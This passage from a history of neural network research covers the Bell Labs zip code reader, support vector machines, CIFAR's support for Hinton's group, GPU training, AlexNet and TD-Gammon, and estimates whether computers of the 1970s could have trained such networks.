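Papert told Olazaran that anybody could have done the 1986 experiments "without much funding even in the 1960s". He was belittling backpropagation, but a rough calculation supports his claim. In one of the larger demonstrations, a network with four inputs and four hidden units learned to compute parity after 45,200 presentations. The network had about 25 adjustable numbers, so the run needed a few million multiplications, which a large computer of 1970 could have finished within minutes. Computers were therefore fast enough for a demonstration of this size, and the idea was available by 1972, but Werbos lacked colleagues who thought the problem was worth solving. This is the best evidence in this history that neglect delayed neural networks, perhaps by ten years, although larger problems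 would have remained out of reach for some time even after an earlier demonstration.

### A community of psychologists and physicists

By the time Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published, they had an audience. In 1979 Hinton and James Anderson had organised a small meeting in La Jolla, California, to introduce researchers who did not know they were working on similar problems. In 1981 the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group formed at the University of California, San Diego. It brought together people who had stayed with neural networks through the 1970s and psychologists such as Rumelhart, who had worked on symbolic models of memory and become dissatisfied with them. Only three of the sixteen members Olazaran lists worked in computer science departments. Jerome Feldman, who attended a series of small meetings with the group between 1981 and 1984, called the participants "a small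 kind of revolutionary cell".

John Hopfield's 1982 paper drew physicists into the field by treating a network's memories as low points in an energy landscape, which was mathematics they already knew. One textbook author estimated that Hopfield and his early converts had recruited a third of the field by the start of 1986. Widrow heard about a 1986 meeting at Snowbird, Utah, and went. Nobody there knew what he looked like, so when a speaker mentioned that Widrow had done the same thing in 1963, he had to raise his hand and introduce himself. By one survey of published abstracts, the number of researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Thomas Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that most of this growth happened outside MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Hinton soon left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on missile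 defence.

The large grants came after backpropagation had been developed. In 1986 the San Diego group submitted a report to DARPA arguing that the field had been "seriously underfunded for a decade at least". DARPA eventually approved $33 million over 28 months, a small part of what its own study had proposed. Craig Fields, a senior official there, called the programme a gamble. He explained that it rested on a belief, with no theory to support it, that large networks would do well on large problems even though small ones had done little on small problems. Some private money came earlier. According to Werbos, Charles Smith was directing a centre at MIT in 1981 when he turned down Werbos's proposal to use backpropagation on neural networks, but he then moved to a foundation in Menlo Park, California, and helped to finance the PDP group from there. If so, a modest grant to the right people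 may have mattered more than DARPA's much larger funding.

Minsky and Papert answered the revival in 1988 with a new edition of *Perceptrons*. They doubted that taking 45,200 trials to learn a four-input problem was a good result, and warned that gradient descent usually becomes impractical as problems grow. NetTalk, the best-known counterexample, was not decisive. It pronounced 95% of the sounds correctly in its training text and 78% in new text from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial program built from hand-written rules, still did better. NetTalk's supporters pointed out that it took a summer to develop, while DECtalk took about 15 years. Dennis Klatt, whose research DECtalk was based on, replied that the part comparable to NetTalk had taken three years.

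### The zip code reader

A better test came from Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Lawrence Jackel and Richard Howard had set up a department there in 1984, and the US Postal Service supplied it with images of handwritten zip codes from real envelopes. Law traces the results in *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996*. The first system, in 1988, relied on features that its designers had chosen by hand, and it misread 6% of digits.

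LeCun joined the group that year and replaced the hand-made features with learned ones. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a single network that took an image of a digit and classified it. The input was a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels. The first hidden layer consisted of 12 grids of 64 units, and each unit took its input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. All the units in a grid had the same 25 weights, so a grid that detected a short vertical stroke in one corner would detect it anywhere in the image. The second hidden layer combined the results in the same way.

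Sharing weights was a direct answer to the perceptron's trouble with shapes that moved around the picture, since whatever the training discovered about one place now applied to all of them. It also kept the number of adjustable values small:

| Layer | Units | Adjustable values |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 768 | 1,068 |
| Second hidden layer | 192 | 2,592 |
| Third hidden layer | 30 | 5,790 |
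| Output, one unit per digit | 10 | 310 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,760 |

The network had more than 60,000 connections, so without sharing it would have had to learn over six times as many values from the same 7,291 training images. Training took 23 passes through those images and three days on a SUN-4/260 workstation. The network misread 5% of the 2,007 digits it had not been trained on, or about 100. After rebuilding the network in 2022, Karpathy wrote in *Deep Neural Nets* that it was, to his knowledge, the earliest real-world application of a network trained end to end with backpropagation.

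A post office can send a doubtful envelope to a clerk, so it is useful for a machine to flag the digits it is likely to misread. A companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989), reported an error rate of 1% when the network rejected about 9% of the digits. The paper also warned that some test images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so no reader could have scored 100%. The Bell Labs group put the human error rate at about 2.5%, and by 1990 an improved network had reached 3.4%.

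Law's main argument is that the group's comparisons with the brain hid how much work people did. Postal contractors found the zip code on the envelope and cut it into separate digits before the network processed it. LeCun and his colleagues later described this step as a very difficult problem. When the group tried its system on real mail in 1993, about a quarter of handwritten zip codes still went to human sorters. Law's argument is a fair correction to the claims in the press at the time, but it does not weaken the result on single digits, since earlier programs had received the same help.

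Bell Labs also had resources that few universities could match. Its engineers designed chips for the networks, including ANNA, which could process 1,000 characters a second. After field trials, the technology went into NCR's cheque-reading machines in 1996. To separate the digits, the cheque reader tried many ways of cutting up the written amount, scored each one and kept the best. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) reported that it read 82% of amounts on business cheques correctly, misread 1% and rejected the rest, and that it was processing several million cheques a day.

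### Support vector machines

Many researchers turned from neural networks to the support vector machine, a method that came from the same department. The mathematician Vladimir Vapnik had worked since the 1960s on the question of when a rule learned from examples will hold for new ones. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, acknowledges that his theory produced no widely used algorithm for a quarter of a century. He joined Jackel's group around 1990. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, dates the invention of the support vector machine to 1991, when Bernhard Boser, who had helped build the zip code reader, decided to program one of Vapnik's algorithms and Isabelle Guyon suggested combining it with a mathematical shortcut called the kernel trick.

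A support vector machine looks for the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest possible gap on either side. Label each training example y = +1 or y = −1 and call its list of measurements x. The machine needs weights w and a constant b such that

y (w·x + b) ≥ 1

for every example. The gap between the classes then has a width of 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, so the widest gap comes from the smallest weights that satisfy the condition. The error landscape for this problem is a single bowl. Training always reaches the bottom, and two people with the same data and settings get the same answer. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to data that no boundary separates perfectly, by allowing some examples on the wrong side at a price.

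A straight boundary cannot solve exclusive-or, but it can if the machine also receives the product of the two inputs. With +1 for on and −1 for off, the product is −1 exactly when one input is on and the other is off. The difficulty is that a 28-by-28 picture has about 16 billion different products of four points. The kernel trick avoids calculating them. For two examples x and z with two measurements each,

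(x·z)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²

which is what one would get by building all the products for both examples and then comparing them. Squaring one number does the same job, and raising it to the fourth power covers products of four points. The machine needs only such comparisons between examples, so it never has to build the long lists.

Hinton accurately describes support vector machines as a clever reincarnation of the perceptron, with a large layer of fixed features and one layer of learned weights. A machine that uses products of four pixels is a perceptron of order four in Minsky and Papert's sense, and their theorem about parity still applies to it. By the 1990s hardly anyone considered that an objection, since reading handwriting does not require computing parity.

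Support vector machines were attractive partly because of their mathematical guarantees. In a trained machine, the boundary depends only on the examples at the edge of the gap or on the wrong side of it, which are called support vectors. Removing any other example and training again gives the same boundary, which still classifies the missing example correctly. The expected error on new data is therefore no larger than the expected share of support vectors. If 300 out of 10,000 examples are support vectors, an error rate of around 3% or less is likely. Neural networks had no similar guarantee. However, the machines' actual error was often much lower than the guarantee required, and at the end of the decade no theory could yet explain why they performed so well.

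### Scores on the same digits

The two methods met on a benchmark of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, compared several methods on accuracy, speed and memory in 1995, with Guyon, Cortes and Vapnik among the authors, so supporters of both sides had a hand in it. LeCun and colleagues published a fuller set of results in 1998:

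| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| One layer of learned weights | 12.0% |
| Ordinary network, one hidden layer of 300 units | 4.7% |
| Support vector machine, on straightened digits | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5, a successor to the zip code network | 0.95% |
| Support vector machine with distorted copies of digits added | 0.8% |
| LeNet-5 with distorted copies of digits added | 0.8% |
| Three earlier LeNets voting together | 0.7% |

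On 10,000 test digits, error rates of 0.95% and 1.1% differ by 15 mistakes, which could easily be due to chance. The best networks and the best support vector machines were about equally accurate.

LeCun and colleagues thought the support vector machine's score was more remarkable than LeNet-5's because it had no built-in knowledge of images. It would have done just as well if the pixels of every image had been scrambled in the same way, whereas LeNet-5 relied on neighbouring pixels being related. The ordinary network, which also had no built-in knowledge of images, had a much higher error rate of 4.7%. A researcher working with medical records or financial data, which contain no images, could reasonably conclude from this table that support vector machines were better.

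### Why interest fell again

Support vector machines were also much easier to use. Hinton concedes that they needed less expertise and gave repeatable results. The user of a neural network had to choose the number of layers and units, the step size and the starting weights, and a bad choice could ruin the training. Training was slow, too. LeNet-5 took two to three days to train, about as long as the 1989 network, because the group used its faster computers to train a larger network on more data.

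The obvious way to improve an ordinary network was to add more hidden layers, but this usually failed because the learning signal shrank as it passed back through them. In the worked example above, the signal for the weight into H1 was multiplied by that unit's slope, 0.197, and the slope of this sigmoid is never more than 0.25. Each extra layer multiplies the signal by another such slope. With ten layers and weights of about 1, the first layer receives at most 0.25¹⁰ of the signal, or about one part in a million, so it hardly learns. Hinton adds that people usually made this worse by starting with weights that were too small. Networks with loops, which he thought the most exciting kind, had the same problem. The Bell Labs networks were the main exception because they used shared weights.

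The cheque reader was a commercial success, but when AT&T broke itself up in 1996, the researchers and development engineers who had worked on it and NCR ended up in three different companies. Meanwhile, much of AI was moving to other statistical methods. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which became the standard after 1995, had one chapter out of 27 on neural networks. People still used neural networks to detect credit card fraud and as models in psychology, but by the late 1990s most serious machine learning researchers had, in Hinton's words, "given up on backpropagation".

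Hinton later blamed computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small, and poorly chosen starting weights. He had defended neural networks throughout those years and gave this explanation after they had succeeded, so it is the one we would expect from him. But it fits the digit results. Networks kept up with other methods only on digit reading, the one task that had tens of thousands of labelled examples and a company's computers.

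In 1995, Jackel and Vapnik made two bets at Bell Labs about the future of neural networks. Jackel bet Vapnik a dinner that by 2000 there would be a theoretical explanation of why large neural networks worked well on large datasets. By the usual statistical reasoning, a network with more adjustable values than training examples, such as the zip code reader, ought to have memorised its examples and failed on new ones. Vapnik would win if nobody had explained this by then, or if he had explained it himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using networks like those of 1995. Jackel lost the first bet because no such theory had appeared. Vapnik lost the second because LeCun and others were still using and developing these networks. Neither bet was about the size of computers or datasets, which Hinton considers the real obstacle.

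### Whether the researchers were right to leave

Choosing other methods over neural networks was reasonable for most individual researchers. Someone in 1997 with a few thousand examples and one workstation would probably have got better results from a support vector machine, sooner and with less trouble. Nobody had a reliable way to train deep networks, and counting on them to improve with size was still the gamble Fields had described a decade earlier.

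The move away from neural networks is harder to defend for the field as a whole. In published results, they and support vector machines did about equally well on images, which was a reason to keep working on both. LeNet-5 also needed less arithmetic to read a digit than the support vector machines that matched it, and LeCun and colleagues predicted in 1998 that the advantage of neural networks would grow as datasets did. Researchers could have tested that prediction by training both methods on larger and larger samples and comparing how fast their errors fell. They could also have experimented with starting weights without new hardware. A few small groups did continue, including LeCun's, Hinton's in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Lugano, and the work on deep networks that revived interest in 2006 came from Hinton's group.

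## The return of neural networks, 2004 to 2012

In 2004 Geoffrey Hinton won support for a small research programme from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit organisation backed largely by governments. Eight years later he and two students won the main contest in image recognition with a neural network they had trained on two graphics cards. In between, the field gained a new way of training deep networks, much faster chips to train them on and a much larger collection of labelled photographs. These advances arrived so close together that their effects are hard to tell apart, but a few experiments help to separate them.

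### The CIFAR programme

Hinton had belonged to CIFAR since 1987. *Reach 2025* (Do, 2025) reports that the offer of a CIFAR fellowship was part of the reason he moved to Canada. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed the 2004 programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, to understand how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) lists Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Max Welling and Sebastian Seung among the early members from outside Canada. Hinton led the group for ten years.

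CIFAR had no laboratory for them to work in. Members of its programmes stay at their own universities, receive some money for research and for taking part, and usually meet two or three times a year, according to an evaluation by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2017), the ministry that has funded CIFAR since 1987. Hinton's programme also ran a summer school, which began in 2005 with 28 participants. The page for the University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) lists tutorials by Hinton and Bengio on deep networks alongside others on biological vision, so the school was still partly a meeting of brain scientists.

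Each other's company mattered to neural network researchers because the rest of computer science was unwelcoming. In *Rogue to vogue* (Hemmadi, 2023), Hugo Larochelle recalls that when he was Bengio's student, a reviewer of his first paper on deep networks found the ideas interesting but rejected the paper because it used neural networks.

Published figures for the programme's cost differ widely. Hemmadi reports that CIFAR committed 2.5 million Canadian dollars over five years, or half a million a year. Others put it at about a million a year, or even ten million. CIFAR's *It’s only impossible until it’s not*, a timeline of the institute's first forty years, gives no budget for the programme, and neither does Sandusky's article on the institute's website. Ten million a year is hard to believe, since Government of Canada (2022) puts the budget for all of CIFAR's core activities at about $21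 million a year, and by 2017 the institute was running 14 programmes. If Hemmadi's figure is right, the programme spent about a thirtieth as much per year as DARPA's neural network programme did around 1990, without adjusting for inflation or exchange rates.

### Training one layer at a time

The technical problem was still the shrinking learning signal that had stopped deep networks in the 1990s. Hinton's answer, which he published with colleagues in 2006, was to train each layer separately before using backpropagation at all. This is called pre-training. It needs no labels, because each layer's task is simply to reproduce its own input:

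1. Show the layer an image. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs, puts the total through the sigmoid and switches on with the resulting probability.
2. Run the same connections backwards, so that the hidden units produce a reconstruction of the image.
3. Feed the reconstruction forwards to the hidden units again.
4. Change each weight according to the rule below.

Δw = η (v h − v′ h′)

Here v is the value of a pixel and h the value of a hidden unit for the real image, v′ and h′ are their values for the reconstruction, and η is the step size. Suppose a pixel and a hidden unit are both on, so v h = 1, but in the reconstruction the pixel is 0.3 and the hidden unit is 0.8. The product v′ h′ is then 0.24, and with a step size of 0.1 the weight between them rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.24) = 0.076. This makes the hidden unit more likely to turn the pixel on in the next reconstruction. Once the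 reconstructions resemble the images, the two products are about equal on average, and the weights stop changing much.

The trainer then fixes these weights, treats the hidden units' outputs as a new set of images and trains a second layer on them in the same way. After training several layers, the trainer adds an output layer and only then uses labels and backpropagation, to make small corrections throughout the network. No signal has to pass through many layers until this final stage, when every layer already detects something useful. Pre-training also offered a way to use the huge number of images that nobody had labelled.

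Hinton and his student Ruslan Salakhutdinov reported an error rate of 1.2% on the standard handwritten digits with this method, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine and 1.6% for an ordinary network. None of the three used built-in knowledge of images. The improvement over the support vector machine was only 20 digits in 10,000, but it persuaded people that deep networks could be trained. Salakhutdinov was working at a bank in 2005 when he met Hinton on the street. Hinton invited him to his office and showed him the mathematics, and Salakhutdinov went back to university for a doctorate.

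### Plain networks on graphics chips

In Lugano, Jürgen Schmidhuber's group asked whether deep networks needed pre-training or just more training. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained ordinary networks with two to nine hidden layers by backpropagation, without pre-training or shared weights. Before every pass through the 60,000 training digits, they slightly rotated, stretched and distorted each image, so the networks rarely trained on the same image twice. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once, ran the training about 40 times faster than the computer's main processor could.

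| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best earlier result was 0.39%, from a network that used both shared weights and pre-training. The difference of four digits out of 10,000 could easily be luck, so the new record doesn't prove that plain networks were better, but it does show that they could do as well on this task without shared weights or pre-training.

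The nine-layer network should have been untrainable by the reasoning of the 1990s. Its settings suggest why it wasn't. The units used a different S-shaped curve, whose slope reaches 1.14, whereas the sigmoid's never exceeds 0.25. The starting weights were random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05, with a typical size of 0.029. In a layer of 1,000 units, a unit receives 1,000 of these small contributions on the backward pass, and because their signs are random they add up to about √1000, or 31.6, times a single one. The signal therefore changes at each layer by a factor of up to

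31.6 × 0.029 × 1.14 ≈ 1.04

so at the start of training it keeps roughly its original size. Nothing here was new in 2010. The curve came from LeCun's work of the 1990s, and anyone could have chosen different starting weights.

A second paper makes it possible to estimate how much of the improvement came from the deformed images. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reports results for seven small networks, each with one hidden layer of 800 units, trained on the original digits. On average they got 180 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. Seven networks of the same size, trained on deformed digits, averaged 69 mistakes. The large network with five hidden layers made 35. So the extra images removed about 111 mistakes, and the extra size and depth another 34. But the two effects are not really independent, because the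 group found that a network with 12 million weights would have memorised the training set without a constant supply of new images.

Pre-training also looks better in these figures than in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (Schmidhuber, 2013), which compares Hinton's 1.2% with the 0.35% from Lugano. Hinton's network was trained without deformed digits, and it did well compared with other networks trained on the same plain digits. Pre-training seems to have been mainly a substitute for labelled data, and it lost most of its value when people had enough labelled data or could generate it. In Montreal in 2011, Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio similarly found that, with a better type of unit and a large labelled dataset, their deep networks did as well without pre-training as with it.

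The record network would have taken about six months to train on an ordinary processor of 2010, which ran at a fortieth of the GPU's speed. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that processors were at least 20 times slower when the first networks were tested on these digits in the 1990s, so training would have taken roughly ten years then, which was out of the question. But their networks got below 1% error in under two hours on the GPU, equivalent to about two months on a 1990s machine. A laboratory could have run a two-month experiment, though that is a long time to wait for one that everyone expects to fail. A researcher in 1998 would also have lacked the best method of distorting the digits, which Patrice Simard and his colleagues at Microsoft published in 2003. Even so, researchers could probably have found the first sign that plain deep networks worked years before they did.

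GPUs became practical for this work quite suddenly. Manufacturers designed them for video games, and until 2007 programmers had to express any other calculation as a series of drawing operations. Microsoft researchers did this with neural networks in 2005, for modest gains in speed. In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a language similar to C. Two years later Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Ng at Stanford reported that pre-training ran up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core processor. This cut the time for a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for this kind of luck, in which an approach benefits from the available hardware for reasons unrelated to its merits.

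### Speech recognition

Speech recognition was the first large industry to switch to neural networks. A speech recogniser of the time cut the sound into slices of about a hundredth of a second. One component scored how well each slice fitted each possible speech sound, and another found the most likely sequence of words. For decades the scoring component had used mixtures of bell curves. In the summer of 2009 Hinton's students replaced them with a deep, pre-trained network that took several neighbouring slices as input together.

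Hinton has since said that the result beat anything companies had produced in thirty years of research. On the standard test of recognising individual speech sounds, the improvement was small at first, from an error rate of 24.4% to 23.0%. The gain was much larger when Microsoft tried the method on ordinary telephone conversations in 2011. With 309 hours of training speech, the older kind of system got 27.4% of words wrong and the neural network got 18.5% wrong. The older kind needed more than 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%. This second comparison was probably more persuasive to a company that pays people to transcribe speech.

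*Canada helped lay the foundations for today's AI boom* (Hemmadi, 2023) describes how the method spread. Microsoft and IBM took two of the students as interns. Hinton offered a third, Navdeep Jaitly, to the maker of the BlackBerry, but the company declined. Jaitly went instead to Google, which built the technology into Android. Large companies were therefore using deep networks before the contest that made the networks famous.

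### ImageNet and AlexNet

The photographs came from outside the neural network community. The computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues collected pictures from the Web and paid large numbers of online workers to check what was in them. They published the first version of the collection, called ImageNet, in 2009, and by 2012 it held about 15 million pictures. From 2010, an annual contest used part of it, with 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. Many of the categories were hard to tell apart, such as breeds of dog. A system could make five guesses for each test picture and scored an error if all five were wrong.

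Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the 2012 ImageNet competition with the network now called AlexNet. It had five layers with shared weights, like those in LeCun's zip code reader, followed by three fully connected layers, and about 60 million weights. The network was too large for one graphics card's memory, so Krizhevsky put half the units on each of two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. Training made about 90 passes through the images and took five or six days.

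AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%. The runner-up, which fed measurements designed by experts into a simpler learning method, got 26.2%, about the same as the previous year's winner. AlexNet reached 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the larger ImageNet collection. A single network had an error rate of about 18%, which would still have won easily.

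Most of the design was old:

| Ingredient | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa's thesis of 1970; widely known from 1986 |
| Shared weights | Fukushima, 1979; LeCun trained them with backpropagation in 1989 |
| Passing on only the strongest response in each small patch | 1990s |
| Altered copies of training images | Around 1990 |
| Rectified units | 1960s, revived between 2009 and 2011 |
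| Training such networks on GPUs | Microsoft, 2005; Lugano, 2011 |
| ImageNet | 2009 |
| Dropout | Hinton's group, 2012 |

A rectified unit outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

f(x) = max(0, x)

A rectified linear unit has a slope of exactly 1 whenever it is on, so it passes the learning signal back without shrinking it. In a smaller test, Krizhevsky's team found that a network of these units reached the same training error about six times faster than one with S-shaped units. The test used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small labelled pictures that Krizhevsky had helped create and that was named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

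Dropout reduced the risk that the network would memorise its training pictures. For each picture, the program switched off a random half of the units in two of the ordinary layers. No unit could then depend on any particular other unit, so each had to learn something useful by itself. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that the network overfitted badly without dropout. The technique was new but very simple, and it would have run on any computer.

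AlexNet had about 6,000 times as many adjustable values as the zip code reader of 1989, and 165 times as many training images. If one GPU of AlexNet's time did the work of 40 ordinary processors, and those were 20 times faster than the processors of the 1990s, a single 1990s computer would have needed more than twenty years to train AlexNet. Researchers could have made up for slower computers by waiting longer when training on the digits, but a wait of this length would have been impractical.

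AlexNet's designers left out pre-training to keep their experiments simple, although they still expected it to help. The same year, Google trained a network without labels on a much larger scale. According to Toronto Life, its engineers gave millions of frames from YouTube videos to a network running on 16,000 processors, and it learned to recognise cats. But for several years afterwards, the field followed AlexNet and trained on labelled data.

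### Rival claims to the credit

Schmidhuber, who describes himself as "obsessed with proper credit assignment", gives a history in which Toronto plays a smaller part. He dates pre-training to his own 1991 system, a stack of networks that processed sequences. Each network learned to predict its next input and passed only the inputs it failed to predict to the network above, so higher networks received shorter summaries. He points out that his group won its first official contests in 2009, for connected handwriting, and had won eight by 2012. In a 2011 contest on traffic signs, its GPU-trained network made half as many errors as people and a sixth as many as the best method without a neural network. Schmidhuber calls AlexNet a variant of that network and says that Toronto adopted his group's design.

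He is right about the order of events. A deep network with shared weights, trained by backpropagation on GPUs, was beating other methods in open competition a year before AlexNet. "Adopted" is harder to establish. Krizhevsky's paper cites the work from Lugano, but he wrote his own GPU code, both groups were building on Fukushima and LeCun, and Microsoft had put similar networks on GPUs before either of them. AlexNet added scale. Traffic signs are designed to be easy to recognise, so people who worked on ordinary photographs could reasonably doubt that success with signs or digits would carry over.

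CIFAR makes a larger claim for itself in *Something to celebrate* (2018), where its president writes that deep learning "was developed under CIFAR’s auspices" when no company would have invested in it. The claim about companies is wrong. Microsoft was employing people to improve neural networks in 2003, and a company called Lifeware helped to pay for the digit experiments in Lugano, alongside a Swiss government fund for applied research. Whether deep learning was developed under CIFAR's auspices depends on what counts as auspices. The Canadian ministry's evaluators found it difficult to attribute any particular success to the institute. They warned that most CIFAR projects have several funders, and that members often make their discoveries in their main jobs, which others pay for.

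The Lugano group is the closest thing to a test of what would have happened without the programme. It was not a member and saw little need for pre-training, yet it developed the same kind of network at about the same time. This suggests that chips determined when the revival happened. Once CUDA existed, someone was likely to try backpropagation on a large network within a few years, and several people did.

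But there had to be people left who wanted to try it, and the case for CIFAR is much better here. ArnoldIT's *Neural Networks Finally Have Their Day* quotes a Toronto Star report that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were themselves likely to credit CIFAR with keeping the research alive. Bernstein (2018) quotes Philippe Beaudoin, who later founded a company with Bengio, as saying that an extra million dollars was worth less than giving brilliant people time to work together in one room. The people quoted are sympathetic to CIFAR, which published Beaudoin's remark itself, but the careers of two researchers fit what they say. Sutskever attended the summer school as a student, years before AlexNet. Salakhutdinov left banking to work on pre-training, which turned out to be mostly unnecessary, and then stayed in the field. Drawing people like him into the field may have been a more important effect of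 pre-training than helping to train networks.

I therefore credit CIFAR with having a trained group ready when the chips and photographs became available, and perhaps with bringing the breakthrough forward by a year or two. It could do this on half a million dollars a year because universities already paid the members' salaries and research councils covered many of their other costs. Supporting another neglected approach in the same way would probably take more money if no tenured researchers already believed in it.

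## Could more money have brought neural networks forward?

Extra money speeds up research only if it can buy whatever is in short supply. Rosenblatt lacked a way to train hidden layers. After Werbos found one, the field lacked people willing to try it, and paying a few salaries might have ended that shortage. The later periods are harder to judge because researchers then lacked both data and fast computers, and nobody knew which shortage mattered more.

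### A backgammon player for 1970

A program that learns by playing against itself has no shortage of data, so it is a good test of whether computers were fast enough. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* describes one such program, TD-Gammon, a backgammon player that Tesauro trained at IBM in the early 1990s. Its network estimates White's chance of winning from a board position. To choose a move, the program scores the position that each legal move would lead to and picks the best one for the side whose turn it is.

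Suppose the network puts White's chance at 50% in one position and at 56% in the next. The later estimate is usually better, because it is closer to the end of the game, so the program uses backpropagation to raise the earlier one slightly. It also corrects the estimates before that, by smaller and smaller amounts:

Δw = η (P′ − P)(g₀ + 0.7 g₁ + 0.49 g₂ + …)

Here P is the earlier estimate, P′ is the later one and η is the step size. g₀ is the effect on P of a small change in the weight, and g₁ and g₂ are the effects of that change on the estimates one and two moves before P. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces P′.

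Before training, the networks won about 1% of their games against Gammontool, a typical commercial program. One with 40 hidden units and no built-in knowledge of backgammon learned to win 66%. The largest, with 80 hidden units and some hand-designed features, won 73%, which is close to expert level. It lost a day-long match to Bill Robertie, a two-time world champion, by only 18 games to 13.

Yuxi Liu, who has written a history of the dispute over perceptrons, estimates that training TD-Gammon took about 20 trillion (2 × 10¹³) operations. That agrees with the figures in Tesauro's paper and in a later article, Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995):

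- Scoring one position takes a multiplication and an addition for each of 25,000 weights, or 50,000 operations.
- A player has about 20 legal moves per roll of the dice, so each turn takes 1 million operations.
- A game of 55 turns takes 55 million.
- The 300,000 training games take about 16.5 trillion, and correcting the weights adds perhaps another 3 trillion.

The training time leads to the same answer. Tesauro's largest network needed over a month on an IBM RS/6000 workstation. Business Wire's *RISC system/6000 POWERstations AND POWERservers set the pace for price/performance* (1990) lists the slowest machines in that family at 7.4 million operations a second. A month at that speed comes to 19 trillion operations.

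The Control Data 7600 was one of the fastest computers of 1970. According to the label on the Computer History Museum's *7600 supercomputer section*, the first 7600 was delivered in January 1969, cost $5.1 million and performed 36 million operations a second. At that peak speed, TD-Gammon's training would have taken six and a half days. Carefully written programs ran at about 10 million operations a second, so the training would more realistically have taken 23 days.

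The machine would also have broken down along the way. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) received a 7600 in 1971. According to NCAR's *Cray 7600 supercomputer*, it failed so often that the staff needed a few years to build good ways of recovering interrupted jobs.

Computing became much cheaper over the next twenty years. In the table below, the Cray's speed comes from NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3* and its price from NCAR's *CRAY 1A*.

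| Computer | Price | Million operations per second | Price per million operations per second | Time to train TD-Gammon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Data 7600, 1969 | $5.1 million | 36 | $142,000 | 6.4 days |
| Cray-1A, 1977 | $8.86 million | 160 | $55,000 | 1.4 days |
| IBM RS/6000, 1990 | $12,995 | 7.4 | $1,800 | 31 days |

The first two speeds are peaks, but IBM measured the RS/6000's speed on a standard test, so the real fall in price was steeper than the table suggests. The last row assumes that the cheapest RS/6000 was the slowest. Liu assumed a 1970 price of one dollar for a million operations a second, which is about 140,000 times too low.

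A laboratory could have paid for time on a 7600, though hardly anyone would have bought one to play backgammon. Spread over five years, the purchase price comes to $85,000 a month, which is within the range of monthly rents in 1968, $62,000 to $155,000. At that rate, a 23-day run would have cost about $65,000, more than the $40,000 or $50,000 that Denicoff remembered as the usual scale of support from the Office of Naval Research. ARPA could have paid for dozens of runs out of one year's budget for speech recognition.

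The first signs of success would have been much cheaper. Tesauro found that his networks played better the more hidden units they had, and that training time grew with the square of the number of weights. Training three networks, with 0, 10 and 20 hidden units, would have taken about 80 hours on the 7600 and cost around $10,000, which a small grant could have covered.

Limited computing power did not rule out TD-Gammon in 1970, but it would have made people reluctant to try. Tesauro tested networks without built-in knowledge only as a baseline, and was surprised by how much they learned. A researcher is more likely to test an unpromising idea on an office workstation than on a rented supercomputer.

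Nobody had the complete method in 1970 either. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned from games against itself in 1959, but it only adjusted the weights of features that people had designed. Tesauro also used a learning rule that Richard Sutton first published in 1988. A good backgammon program would not have settled the argument with symbolic AI, because Hans Berliner's BKG, developed in the 1970s, won a short match against the world champion in 1979, and Robertie judged it only a little weaker than the first TD-Gammon.

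### The 1989 network with modern methods

The zip code network of 1989 needed even less computing. It used about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions to classify an image, and perhaps three times that to learn from one. Training took 23 passes through 7,291 images, or roughly 64 billion operations, which a 7600 running at 10 million a second could have done in under two hours. A laboratory could have shown around 1970 that such a network worked, if anyone had known how to design it and had the digit images to train it, although a $5 million computer would have been too expensive to put in every sorting room.

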